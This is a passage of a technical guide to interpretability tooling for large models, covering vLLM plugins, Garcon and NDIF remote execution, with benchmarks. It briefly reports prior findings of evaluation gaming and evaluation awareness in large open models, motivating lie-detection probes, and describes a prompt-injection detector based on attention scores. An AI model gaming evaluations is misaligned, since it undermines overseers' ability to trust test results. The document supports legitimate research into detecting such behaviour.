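In the two-GPU MLP, a Penzai user would insert a layer that adds (1, 1) to the MLP's output. The code refers to the full output, so the answer is (6, 10) however JAX divides the matrices. The rule that keeps only the largest hidden neuron would give (2, 8), and neuron 1 would keep its number. Communication between the GPUs still takes time and memory, but the researcher doesn't have to write the code for it. JAX also lets users write code for each device separately, and that code has to follow the same rules for shards and partial sums as in PyTorch.

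According to *Penzai + Treescope*, this works for captured activations, edits and fine-tuning, and Penzai includes a utility for splitting a model across devices. Treescope can display models from other JAX libraries even when their weights are spread across several accelerators.

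## How do inference-engine plugins reach models near a trillion parameters?

An inference engine such as vLLM already splits large models across GPUs and machines. An interpretability plugin relies on the engine for this and adds code that reads or changes activations while the model runs. In April 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described using their plugin vLLM-Lens to run lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. They wanted to study a model this large because earlier research had found signs of evaluation gaming and evaluation awareness in the largest open models but not in smaller ones.

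Ordinary hooks work badly in vLLM, mostly because of the same features that make it fast.

### Why vLLM is faster than Transformers

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory. An H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of Llama-3.1-8B, which limits a single request to about 210 tokens per second. The GPU can use each weight it reads for many requests in little extra time. With 64 requests in the batch, the limit rises to about 13,400 tokens per second in total, so keeping the batch full increases an engine's throughput the most.

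Hugging Face's standard `generate` function keeps a batch together until the longest answer is complete. If four answers have 10, 20, 30 and 500 tokens, the batch runs for 500 steps, and only 560 of the 2,000 tokens it computes are useful. vLLM uses dynamic batching, so when one request ends, the scheduler replaces it with a waiting request at the next step. vLLM also allocates memory for keys and values in small blocks as each text grows, instead of reserving space for the longest possible answer, so more requests fit on the GPU.

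The institute's researchers estimate that Transformers is slower than vLLM by a factor on the order of ten.

### A flat batch that changes at every step

In Transformers, the residual stream has shape [batch, position, width]. vLLM puts the tokens of all current requests one after another in a tensor of shape [tokens, width]. Two successive steps might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Rows |
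|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts with a five-token prompt; B and C each continue an answer | A: 0–4, B: 5, C: 6 |
| 2 | B has finished; A and C continue; D starts with a three-token prompt | A: 0, C: 1, D: 2–4 |

A hook that edits row 5 changes request B in the first step, but there is no row 5 in the second. In Transformers, `output[:, -1]` selects the last token, but here it selects the last coordinate of every vector.

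vLLM can also spread a long prompt over several steps, a feature called chunked prefill. If the first step processes 512 tokens, token 700 is row 188 of that request's part of the second step. A hook therefore needs to know how many tokens of the prompt the engine has already processed.

Many vLLM layers also return the residual stream as two tensors, which lets a single GPU program add and normalize them together. The first holds the latest block's output, and the second holds the stream before that output is added. If they are (1, 2) and (4, 0), the stream is (5, 2). Adding a steering vector to either tensor gives the right sum, but zeroing only the first leaves a stream of (4, 0), and a probe that reads only the first misses most of the stream. *VERS* (2026), a study that steers reasoning models inside vLLM, therefore uses a hook that edits the sum of the two tensors.

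### Recorded GPU operations skip Python hooks

Python takes time to launch each of the many small GPU operations in a forward pass. vLLM avoids most of this delay by recording sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, at start-up for a set of batch sizes and then replaying them. It also compiles parts of the model, which can merge several operations into one.

During a replay, Python doesn't run the model's code, so a hook attached after the recording never fires. If the hook was already there, its GPU operations are recorded and replayed, but its Python conditions aren't checked again, so a branch skipped during the recording is skipped for every later request.

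The simplest fix is to load the model with `enforce_eager=True`. This turns off compilation and CUDA graphs, so ordinary hooks run again, but the model runs more slowly.

A faster remedy is to make the capture itself a GPU operation. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe DMI-Lib, which does this as follows:

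1. DMI-Lib adds hook points to the model before vLLM records its graphs. They look like TransformerLens' identity modules, but each one calls a custom GPU operation.
2. During a replay, that operation copies the activation into a reserved buffer on the GPU.
3. A separate thread moves the data from the buffer to main memory while the model continues.
4. DMI-Lib matches each copy with the request and tokens it belongs to, using a list it prepared before the step.

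If the buffer fills faster than the thread can empty it, the user can slow the model down or stop recording some requests. Yu and colleagues measured 7.3 milliseconds per output token with DMI-Lib recording every hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, and 7.0 without DMI-Lib. DMI-Lib only reads activations, so steering a model requires another tool.

### How vLLM-Lens follows a request

With vLLM-Lens, the user attaches instructions to an individual request. This example uses Inspect, the institute's framework for evaluating models, to read the residual stream at layer 21:

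```
config = GenerateConfig(
    max_tokens=1,
    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [21]}})

output = await model.generate(messages, config=config)
stream = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

For steering, the user passes a `SteeringVector` with the vector, the layers, the token positions and a strength. The project page of vLLM-Lens for version 1.1.0 describes what happens next:

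1. The plugin intercepts the request and takes out the extra instructions. It attaches PyTorch hooks if they aren't there yet and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's workers, normally one process per GPU.
2. At each step, the hooks read vLLM's own records of the batch. One is a list of request IDs, and the other, `query_start_loc`, gives the row at which each request begins.
3. For steering, the hook edits only the rows of the request that asked for it. It does so on every tensor-parallel rank, since all of them must continue with the same stream.
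4. For capture, only the first tensor-parallel rank saves the activation, because the copies are identical after the all-reduce. The plugin moves the data to main memory and compresses it without loss.
5. When the answer is complete, the plugin collects the activations from the workers and adds them to the response. It drops those for surplus tokens, because vLLM's scheduler often runs a little past the end of an answer.

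In the first step of the table above, `query_start_loc` would be [0, 5, 6, 7]. The core of a steering hook then looks roughly like this, leaving out token positions:

```
def steer(module, args, output):
    hidden, residual = output
    for i, request in enumerate(request_ids):
        if request in vectors:
            start, end = query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1]
            hidden[start:end] += vectors[request]
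    return hidden, residual
```

vLLM-Lens can steer one request in a batch, run a probe on another and leave a third unmodified. Before it was available, its developers say, researchers often generated text with vLLM and then loaded the model again in Transformers to study its activations.

Desai and colleagues wrote in their paper of the same month that existing inference engines and tracing frameworks didn't support steering at several layers during generation. vLLM-Lens does support this, since a steering vector accepts a list of layers.

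### The speed comparison

The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other libraries on one task. Each tool generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset with OPT-30B, a model Meta released in 2022, and had to extract one layer's residual stream for all tokens.

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM without extraction | about 20% faster |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
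| Transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

Most of vLLM-Lens's speed advantage over Transformers comes from the vLLM engine, because plain vLLM was nearly ten times as fast as Transformers on this task. The plugin makes vLLM somewhat slower. It relies on PyTorch hooks, so it presumably has to run without CUDA graphs, which may explain part of the 20% loss.

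Using vLLM isn't enough by itself. nnsight's version for vLLM took about 1.3 times as long as Transformers with hooks. The developers think most of the slowdown came from problems that a pending nnsight change would fix. They also had to process the prompts in batches to keep nnsight from running out of main memory.

The test method may have slowed the other libraries somewhat. vLLM chooses its batch size automatically. For TransformerLens and the tools built on Transformers, the developers started at 512 prompts and halved the number until the run fit in memory. A library that could have fit 250 prompts would therefore have run with only 128. The developers also tuned vLLM-Lens on Isambard, the British cluster where they ran the tests, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

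They expect the advantage to be larger in audits that mix steering, probes and ordinary questions, because vLLM-Lens can run all three in one batch. That is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it.

In a provisional test, the pending version of nnsight matched the speed of vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower with tensor parallelism on four GPUs.

### Kimi K2.5 on 16 GPUs

A second test measured how long vLLM-Lens took on larger models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column multiplies the time by the number of GPUs:

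| Model | Parameters | Machines | Pipeline × tensor parallelism | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 × 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 1 × 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 4 × 4 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 5 | 5 × 4 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 × 4 | 4:26 | 71 |

Kimi K2.5 took just over twice as long as Gemma but used 18 times as much GPU time. It still finished before the smaller GLM-5. All the models here except Gemma are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token, so the total number of parameters is a poor predictor of how long a model takes.

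A trillion parameters take 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. Sixteen 80 GB H100s have 1.28 TB of memory in total, so the Kimi run must have used fewer bits per weight.

The table has no comparison with other tools. The developers couldn't run nnsight's vLLM version across several machines because it ran out of memory on small models with more than 100 samples. Their results show that the method works at this scale and takes minutes, but not how much slower another method would be.

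### What nnsight offers on vLLM

nnsight keeps its usual interface on vLLM. The user writes a trace, and nnsight runs the code in vLLM's workers with access only to the rows of its own prompt. Under tensor parallelism, the backend gathers split activations before the user's code reads them and splits them again after an edit, so the user can refer to each neuron by its full number.

A trace can also run Python conditions on an activation and edit modules inside a layer, while vLLM-Lens can only read the residual stream or add a vector to it. This flexibility may explain part of the difference in speed, because gathering an activation requires communication that copying the residual stream doesn't.

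In April 2026 the institute's researchers wrote that nnsight's vLLM version supported tensor parallelism but not yet pipeline parallelism, and worked with only one vLLM release, which appears to be 0.15.1. nnsight has changed a lot since then. The project page that NDIF published with version 0.8.4 on 23 November 2026 lists vLLM among the supported systems, but gives no speed measurements and doesn't mention pipeline parallelism. The pending change from April has probably arrived by now, so the factor of 10.6 isn't a reliable description of the current version.

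Yu and colleagues measured nnsight running on Transformers instead of vLLM. With seven hooks per layer, nnsight added an average of 62.3% overhead, compared with 46.9% for plain PyTorch hooks. Much of nnsight's overhead in that test therefore came from extracting so much data rather than from the library itself.

### What vLLM can save without a plugin

Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has been able to save the residual stream after chosen layers, which it calls hidden states. The developers merged the feature on 2 March 2026 (fynnsu, *Add hidden states extraction system*, 2026). They built it for people who train draft models for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input.

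Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how the feature reuses this machinery:

1. vLLM loads a dummy draft model and passes it the large model's hidden states.
2. The dummy doesn't compute anything. It stores the hidden states in its own key-value cache, as if they were keys and values.
3. A connector, the part of vLLM that normally moves keys and values between machines, writes them to a file.

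vLLM therefore manages this memory in the same way as the rest of its cache. The user chooses the layers when the engine starts:

```
layers = {"eagle_aux_hidden_state_layer_ids": [18, 36]}

dummy = {"method": "extract_hidden_states",
         "draft_model_config": {"hf_config": layers},
         "num_speculative_tokens": 1}

writer = KVTransferConfig(
    kv_role="kv_producer",
    kv_connector="ExampleHiddenStatesConnector",
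    kv_connector_extra_config={"shared_storage_path": "/tmp/acts"})

llm = LLM("Qwen/Qwen3-8B", speculative_config=dummy,
          kv_transfer_config=writer)
```

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the number 36 selects the output of the last one, before the final normalization. This suggests that 18 selects the output of the 18th layer, which is layer 17 when counting from zero. A probe trained on the output of layer 18, also counting from zero, would then need the number 19.

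The response contains a file path instead of the activations, which would make it too large. In Schmitt-Ulms's example, the activations for 8,000 tokens at four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB.

vLLM's hidden-state extraction feature can save activations but can't change them. Its first version saved them only for the prompt's tokens and worked on several GPUs in a single machine. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, in a copy from 24 November 2026, describes a new option to save them for the answer's tokens too, and says the feature now writes files in the background. It also says that users must turn off chunked prefill, although Schmitt-Ulms had said the design made chunked prefill possible.

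Extracting hidden states also slows vLLM down. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that it cut Qwen3-4B's prompt-processing speed by 20.4% with one prompt at a time and by 41.7% with 32. DMI-Lib cut the speed by 14.0% and 2.7%, even though it saved more types of activation. ProjectDMX develops DMI-Lib, so an independent test would be useful.

### IBM's vLLM Hook

In IBM's plugin, vLLM Hook, users choose activations in a configuration file, much as they do in pyvene. A worker reads or changes the activations during the run, and an optional analyzer turns the saved data into a score. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists three workers in the version of 4 November 2026: one saves hidden states, one saves queries and keys, and one steers the model.

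A plugin can use saved queries and keys to calculate attention patterns, which vLLM's fused kernels never store. One example uses these patterns to detect prompt injection, in which a document contains text meant to give the model new instructions. The configuration for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads and specifies only the last token's query. The analyzer uses that query and the saved keys to calculate how strongly these heads attend to the original instruction. A low score suggests that something else in the prompt has drawn attention away from it. With only the last token's query, a 1,500-token prompt requires 1,500 probabilities per head instead of the 2.25 million in the full attention matrix.

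The published speeds differ widely. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that this detector adds about 1% to a run of roughly one second, while asking the model a second question adds 9%. In its steering example with Phi-3-mini, vLLM took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, while Transformers took 25.1 seconds.

Yu and colleagues got a much worse result in May 2026. At one request per second, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds with vLLM Hook and 12 to 34 milliseconds without it. They call this 10 to 15 times the baseline, but the ratio can't have been more than about 7 where the baseline was 34 milliseconds. Each later token took 5 to 8 times as long as in plain vLLM.

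The two tests collected different amounts of data. Ko and Chen read selected heads, while Yu and colleagues saved the hidden states of every layer, and the model had to wait for each copy to main memory. Both tests also used releases of the plugin from before version 1. Version 1 of vLLM Hook reserves fixed buffers and makes capture and steering part of the recorded CUDA graphs, so Yu's figures no longer describe its default mode. Users can still attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

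IBM also compared the earlier version with vLLM's own extraction feature. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the plugin had much lower latency when it saved only the last token, and the latency didn't grow with prompt length. That advantage comes largely from saving less, since for a 1,500-token prompt the plugin writes one vector per layer and vLLM's feature writes 1,500. For runs that saved all tokens, IBM describes the plugin's values as numerically equivalent to vLLM's and claims an advantage only in GPU memory.

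The built-in feature's extra memory use should come mostly from the hidden states it stores. IBM attributes it to loading a draft model, but that model is a dummy. Storing hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B takes 33 KB per token, which adds 22% to the memory used by the model's ordinary keys and values. Storing them from all 36 layers would take twice as much memory as the keys and values do.

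### Fewer activations and no gradients

These are the main options, as of the versions described above:

| Tool | Can read | Can change | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | residual stream | residual stream, by adding a vector | tensor, pipeline, expert and data; several machines |
| nnsight on vLLM | module inputs and outputs | the same, with any code | tensor (April 2026) |
| vLLM Hook v1 | hidden states, queries, keys | hidden states | tensor |
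| vLLM's own extraction | hidden states | nothing | tensor and data, one machine (at release) |
| DMI-Lib | most activations, but not attention patterns | nothing | tensor, pipeline and expert; each rank saves only what it holds |

The residual stream is enough for probes and steering, but not for finding out which head or neuron produced an effect. vLLM-Lens requires users to edit its source code to add other hooks, and recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to anyone who needs more flexibility.

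Editing the attention pattern inside a fused kernel takes even more work. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a vLLM plugin that replaces the attention code of chosen layers with custom GPU programs. The plugin works with unmodified vLLM, but few interpretability researchers will want to write a GPU program for each experiment.

Ko and Chen claim much broader coverage. In their survey of more than 600 conference papers, they put "programmability" at 12.23% for vLLM's own extraction and 100% for vLLM Hook. The 100% must include methods that require the user to write a new worker, because the three existing workers can't edit a single MLP neuron or compute a gradient.

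Gradients are a problem for all these tools because vLLM doesn't keep the intermediate results that a backward pass needs, and many of its fast GPU kernels have no backward version. Ko and Chen list backpropagation to internal states among the features that vLLM supports poorly or not at all. A researcher who wants to train a direction with distributed alignment search, or estimate the effects of many patches from one gradient, still has to use Transformers or JAX.

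Capturing and steering activations can also conflict with prefix caching. If two requests begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse the first request's keys and values instead of running the shared tokens again, so a hook can't capture those tokens' activations in the second request. If the first request was steered, its cached keys and values could also carry the steering into an unsteered request. Unless a plugin prevents this, the safest choice is to turn prefix caching off with `enable_prefix_caching=False`.

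### New versions and different rounding

vLLM's internal code changes quickly, and plugins depend on it. nnsight supported vLLM 0.15.1 in April 2026, and by November the two machines in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* ran versions 0.24.0 and 0.27.1. One of them used version 3.6.0 of Triton, a language for GPU programs, whereas nnsight 0.5.14 had required exactly 3.5.0 for its vLLM support, according to NDIF's release notes. vLLM Hook v1 needs the second generation of vLLM's model runner, the component that prepares and executes each step.

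Schmitt-Ulms describes the same burden in Speculators, vLLM's library for training draft models. Versions before 0.5.0 called vLLM's internal functions directly and had to be updated as those functions changed. The built-in extraction should be easier to keep working because the vLLM project maintains it.

vLLM's activations also differ slightly from those in Transformers, because its GPU programs add numbers in a different order. These programs can change with the model and the hardware as well. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* used three different attention programs for its six models. Even on one machine, the same prompt can get slightly different activations in a batch of 5 and a batch of 50.

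A hook can itself change a model's output if it separates operations that the compiler would have merged. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM and found that most hook points left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys changed the output in bfloat16 but not in float32.

Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the two libraries can cause bugs when a draft model is trained using one and run in the other. A probe trained on Transformers activations could have the same problem, particularly on examples close to its threshold. It is safer to collect the training activations with the same engine, version and precision that will run the probe. If that isn't possible, the researcher can run a few hundred prompts through both libraries and count how often the probe's classification changes.

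## Can a researcher study a model on someone else's machines?

A vLLM plugin uses GPUs efficiently, but the researcher still needs access to them, and few university groups can reserve the sixteen H100s that the Kimi K2.5 test used. Researchers can instead send the experiment to a machine that already has the model in memory. Anthropic had built such a system for its own staff by 2021. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) now offers one to outside researchers for free.

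### Garcon

Anthropic's interpretability team built Garcon to use hooks on models too large for a single machine, where the usual notebook methods no longer worked (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A researcher launches a server by giving it a name and the location of a stored model, and Garcon works out how many GPUs it needs. The researcher then connects from a notebook and attaches functions, called probes, to named points in the model. Like a PyTorch hook, a probe receives the tensor at its point and can return a changed one. It also receives an object for storing data between runs.

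The server runs one process per GPU. One process listens for requests and sends each one to the others, and they all execute it at the same time. If the probes are on different machines, Garcon collects their results, so the researcher doesn't need to know where each layer is. This took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on software Anthropic already had.

Because the probes run on the server, they can summarize activations there. The team used this to find the ten strongest activations of every MLP neuron over up to millions of texts. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, the ten values for each of its 2.3 million neurons would take up 92 MB, compared with 6.9 petabytes for the full hidden layers for a million prompts of 1,500 tokens.

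The team also came to use Garcon for small models, because they didn't have to wait for a model to load when a server was already running. Servers launched from a notebook shut down after an hour without use.

Accounts differ on whether several people could share a Garcon server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that each user needed a separate copy of the model, because probes can contain any Python code, which would make sharing unsafe. Elhage and colleagues, who built the tool, say several users could share one, since it stored each connection's recordings separately. Separate recordings were probably enough among coworkers, but they don't prevent one user's code from overwriting the weights everyone else is using, so a public service needs more protection.

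### One request, from laptop to result

NDIF keeps open models loaded on shared GPUs and runs nnsight traces on them. The code below patches one activation in Llama 3.1 70B, with `paris` and `rome` as the token numbers of the two answers:

```
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")
layers = model.model.layers

with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
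        clean = layers[40].output[:, -1]
    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
        layers[40].output[:, -1] = clean
        logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
        diff = (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).save()
```

The option `remote=True` sends the work to NDIF. A session groups several traces into one request, so the second trace can use `clean` without the laptop downloading it and sending it back. The request goes through these steps:

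1. The first line builds an empty copy of the model on the laptop, with module names and tensor shapes but no weights. The necessary files come from Hugging Face, which checks whether the user has permission to use the model.
2. nnsight packs the source code of the block, compresses it and sends it to NDIF. It also opens a second connection for status messages.
3. NDIF puts the request in a queue and passes it to the machines that hold the model.
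4. If the model is split across GPUs, every process gets the whole request. NDIF gathers split activations before the user's code reads them and splits them again afterwards.
5. NDIF stores the saved value and notifies the laptop, which downloads it and assigns it to `diff`.

Only one number comes back. The activation in `clean` never leaves the server.

Steps 3 and 4 follow Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' 2024 description, written when nnsight sent an intervention graph instead of code. According to its pull request, version 0.5.16, from January 2026, introduced the current format, which sends source code. Earlier 0.5 versions sent Python bytecode, which can differ between Python versions. Sending source code lets a laptop running Python 3.10 use a server running 3.11.

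A trace that calls a function from a local module can fail with a ModuleNotFoundError because the server doesn't have the user's files. Version 0.5.16 added a `register` function that sends such modules with the request.

The server also has its own version of Transformers, which determines whether a Llama layer returns a bare tensor, as the code above assumes. A trace that works locally on Llama-3.1-8B could therefore fail remotely on the 70B model, or edit the wrong numbers. nnsight's `compare()` function lists the differences between the two installations and highlights those in nnsight, Transformers and PyTorch.

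### What to bring home

Remote execution only pays if the results are small. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran one of their tests over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, these downloads from Llama 3.1 70B would take the following times, for 1,000 prompts of 1,500 tokens:

| What the user saves | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probabilities, all layers | 23 TB | 4.4 days |
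| Residual stream, all layers and tokens | 1.97 TB | 9 hours |
| Residual stream, all layers, last token | 1.31 GB | 22 seconds |
| Mean of the last-token vectors, all layers | 2.6 MB | under 0.1 seconds |
| One logit difference per prompt | 4 KB | negligible |

The mean and the logit differences come from the same forward passes as the full cache. A researcher who knows which statistic they need can therefore avoid nearly all of the download. Exploratory work is harder because each new question requires another request.

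*Remote Execution*, the guide to the probing library lmprobe, describes how the library extracts activations on NDIF once and stores them on the user's disk, so repeated training runs with the same prompts don't need the server. This works for probes, which often need one vector per prompt, but not for patching.

Small downloads could also protect weights. David Bau (2024), who directs NDIF, proposed in a July memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, that companies could host closed models in the same way. Researchers would examine the activations while the company limited outgoing data so tightly that all users together would need many months or years to copy the weights.

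The limit would have to be very low. A closed model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would have 810 GB of weights at 16 bits each. To make those weights take a year to download, the company could let out only 2.2 GB per day across all users. The residual stream of a single 1,500-token prompt in such a model is 6.2 GB. Users could still easily download means and logit differences, but not a full cache. NDIF hosts only open models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation.

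### Which models did researchers study?

The case for a shared service rests partly on a survey in the same paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed surveys, papers without experiments on open transformer models, and those published before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

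Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models had become available. Random guessing gives about 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The survey counted only the largest model in each paper, so the typical experiment probably used an even smaller model.

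The survey's papers all come from one review's reference list, which may favour influential older methods. Some older models had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues assigned them the score of a model of similar size. More importantly, they didn't ask researchers why they chose small models. Cost and engineering are likely reasons, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that such barriers may contribute. But a researcher might also choose GPT-2 small because earlier work has mapped parts of it, and free access to a 405B model wouldn't change that. The figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether NDIF or the vLLM plugins have narrowed the gap.

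### The benchmarks of 2024

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared nnsight with three other libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs, without using NDIF. One of them was baukit, a small set of hook utilities by Bau. The task was activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts like the one about Mary and John. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
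|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the libraries are about equally fast, except that TransformerLens takes about three times as long to load a model, which they attribute to it converting the weights. But their table shows that TransformerLens also took almost three times as long to patch GPT2-XL, though it was slightly faster than the other libraries on the two larger models. The tests used HookedTransformer and the older design of nnsight. TransformerBridge should load faster because it doesn't convert the weights by default.

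The next test compared NDIF with running nnsight on a reserved machine with the same hardware, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the reserved machine grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each patching run. NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

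That threshold depends on how often the user loads the model. On identical hardware, a remote run can't be faster than a local run, because it does the same computation and then sends the result over a network, so any time saved must come from skipping the loading step. If loading takes L seconds and each remote request adds c seconds, NDIF is faster overall for the first L/c requests. nnsight needed 6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, so with an illustrative delay of half a second per request, NDIF would be faster for the first 12 requests. A researcher who keeps a small model loaded all day will get results faster locally, but if the model doesn't fit on the researcher's own machine, there is no local run to compare against.

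The last test compared NDIF with Petals, a service in which volunteers each host some layers of a model and pass activations to one another over the internet. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of both systems on a server with one RTX A6000 GPU, connected by the 60 MB/s network. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals can't run the user's edit on the server, so it has to send the activation to the user's computer and wait for the changed version. For one layer of Llama 3.1 70B and 1,500 tokens, the round trip moves 24.6 MB each way and takes at least 0.8 seconds on that network.

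None of these tests included other users waiting for the same model. The paper describes vLLM as giving no access to a model's internals, which was true of the standard software then but is no longer true.

### What NDIF offers in 2026

The models on NDIF's home page in June 2026 fell into two groups:

| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | hot |
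| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | warm |

A hot model is presumably on the GPUs already, while NDIF has to load a warm one on request. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service runs on one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The H200 machine has about 1.13 TB of GPU memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, and DeepSeek R1 takes about 670 GB at its release precision of 8 bits. The two don't fit in memory together, so NDIF probably loads one at a time. Even at 10 GB per second, loading Llama's 810 GB takes 81 seconds.

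Other models can also start on demand. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) announced that users would eventually be able to deploy any model from Hugging Face, and invited applications for a pilot. By April 2026 its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, advertised on-demand deployment of models, including checkpoints (copies saved during a model's training). The page gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell as examples. It is less clear whether someone with an ordinary account can now start any model or only approved ones. nnsight's `ndif_status` function reports what the service is currently running, so it is more reliable than a printed list.

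NDIF users need a free API key. Education and research users also need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to the questions and answers in NDIF's *The Fabric* from April 2026. lmprobe's guide is too strict when it says that NDIF restricts access to users in the United States. A researcher in Berlin could therefore qualify through a co-author in Boston, and would register through CILogin, which lets people sign in with their university accounts. NDIF's *Get Started* is looser and describes all the models as "open for public use", so anyone without a US connection should ask NDIF before planning a study around the service. The nnsight software has no such restriction.

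Waiting times depend on other users. In the 2024 design, users of the same model took turns, so a user behind ten 30-second requests waited five minutes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' requests in one forward pass, as vLLM does. In non-blocking mode, a script can submit a job and do other work until the result is ready. NDIF's introductory pages give no maximum running time, download size or number of requests, which researchers need to know for a large study.

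One advantage of nnsight's remote traces over the vLLM plugins is that they can include a backward pass to compute gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also describe remote training loops for small added weights. A backward pass could still run out of memory, though. If Llama 3.1 70B runs on a single A40 machine with 192 GB, about 51 GB is left after loading the weights. By the estimate for a standard transformer, a backward pass over 1,500 tokens needs about 33 GB for stored activations, and one over 3,000 tokens would not fit. It therefore makes sense to test the longest prompt first.

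### Running strangers' code

The first version of NDIF partly addressed the safety problem that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saw in Garcon. Users sent each request as an intervention graph, and the server carried out the operations listed in it rather than accepting free-form Python. Users also worked with a copy of the parameters, so their edits didn't affect anyone else's runs.

Since version 0.5.16, nnsight has sent source code packed with cloudpickle, the Python tool Garcon used. This makes traces more flexible, but the request format no longer limits what the code can do. A hostile user might try to read another user's prompts, use the GPUs for something else or attack the network behind them. The server now has to prevent this by isolating each job and restricting what its code can reach. NDIF's introductory pages don't describe these protections, so an outsider can't judge how strong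 they are.

The user has to trust the server as well. It receives every prompt and every line of the experiment, which could rule it out for medical records or unpublished test questions. The server can also send part of a trace back to the laptop to run there. This is useful for code that needs local files, but a compromised server could in principle misuse it.

NDIF publishes its server software as *National Deep Inference Fabric*, so a group with such concerns can run its own copy. A university could keep one model loaded for all its researchers, much as Anthropic did with Garcon, but it would have to supply the GPUs.

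### If the service or the model goes away

NDIF has a grant from the US National Science Foundation and computing time on Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois. Researchers don't have to pay for hardware or split a model themselves, but they depend on the grant being renewed and on a few machines. The H200 machine is the only one on the June list that could hold either of the two largest models by itself, so a fault there would probably stop all work on them.

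The choice of models is also limited. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and neither is as large as Kimi K2.5. To study how the newest open models behave, a researcher may have to wait for NDIF to add one or use vLLM on rented GPUs. Researchers studying a general mechanism can probably use Llama 3.1 70B, and can compare their results with earlier work on it.

If NDIF withdraws a model, other researchers can no longer repeat an experiment there. If the model's weights are open, they can remove `remote=True` and run the experiment on their own hardware. But the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone require eleven 80 GB H100s, which the researchers who most needed the free service are the least likely to have. If a company withdrew a closed model hosted under Bau's proposal, nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

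Even while a model stays online, an update to the server can change what a trace returns. A paper that uses NDIF should report the exact revision of the weights, the date of the runs and the server's package versions, which `compare()` prints. It should also publish the saved values, which are small for most experiments because the user had to download them.
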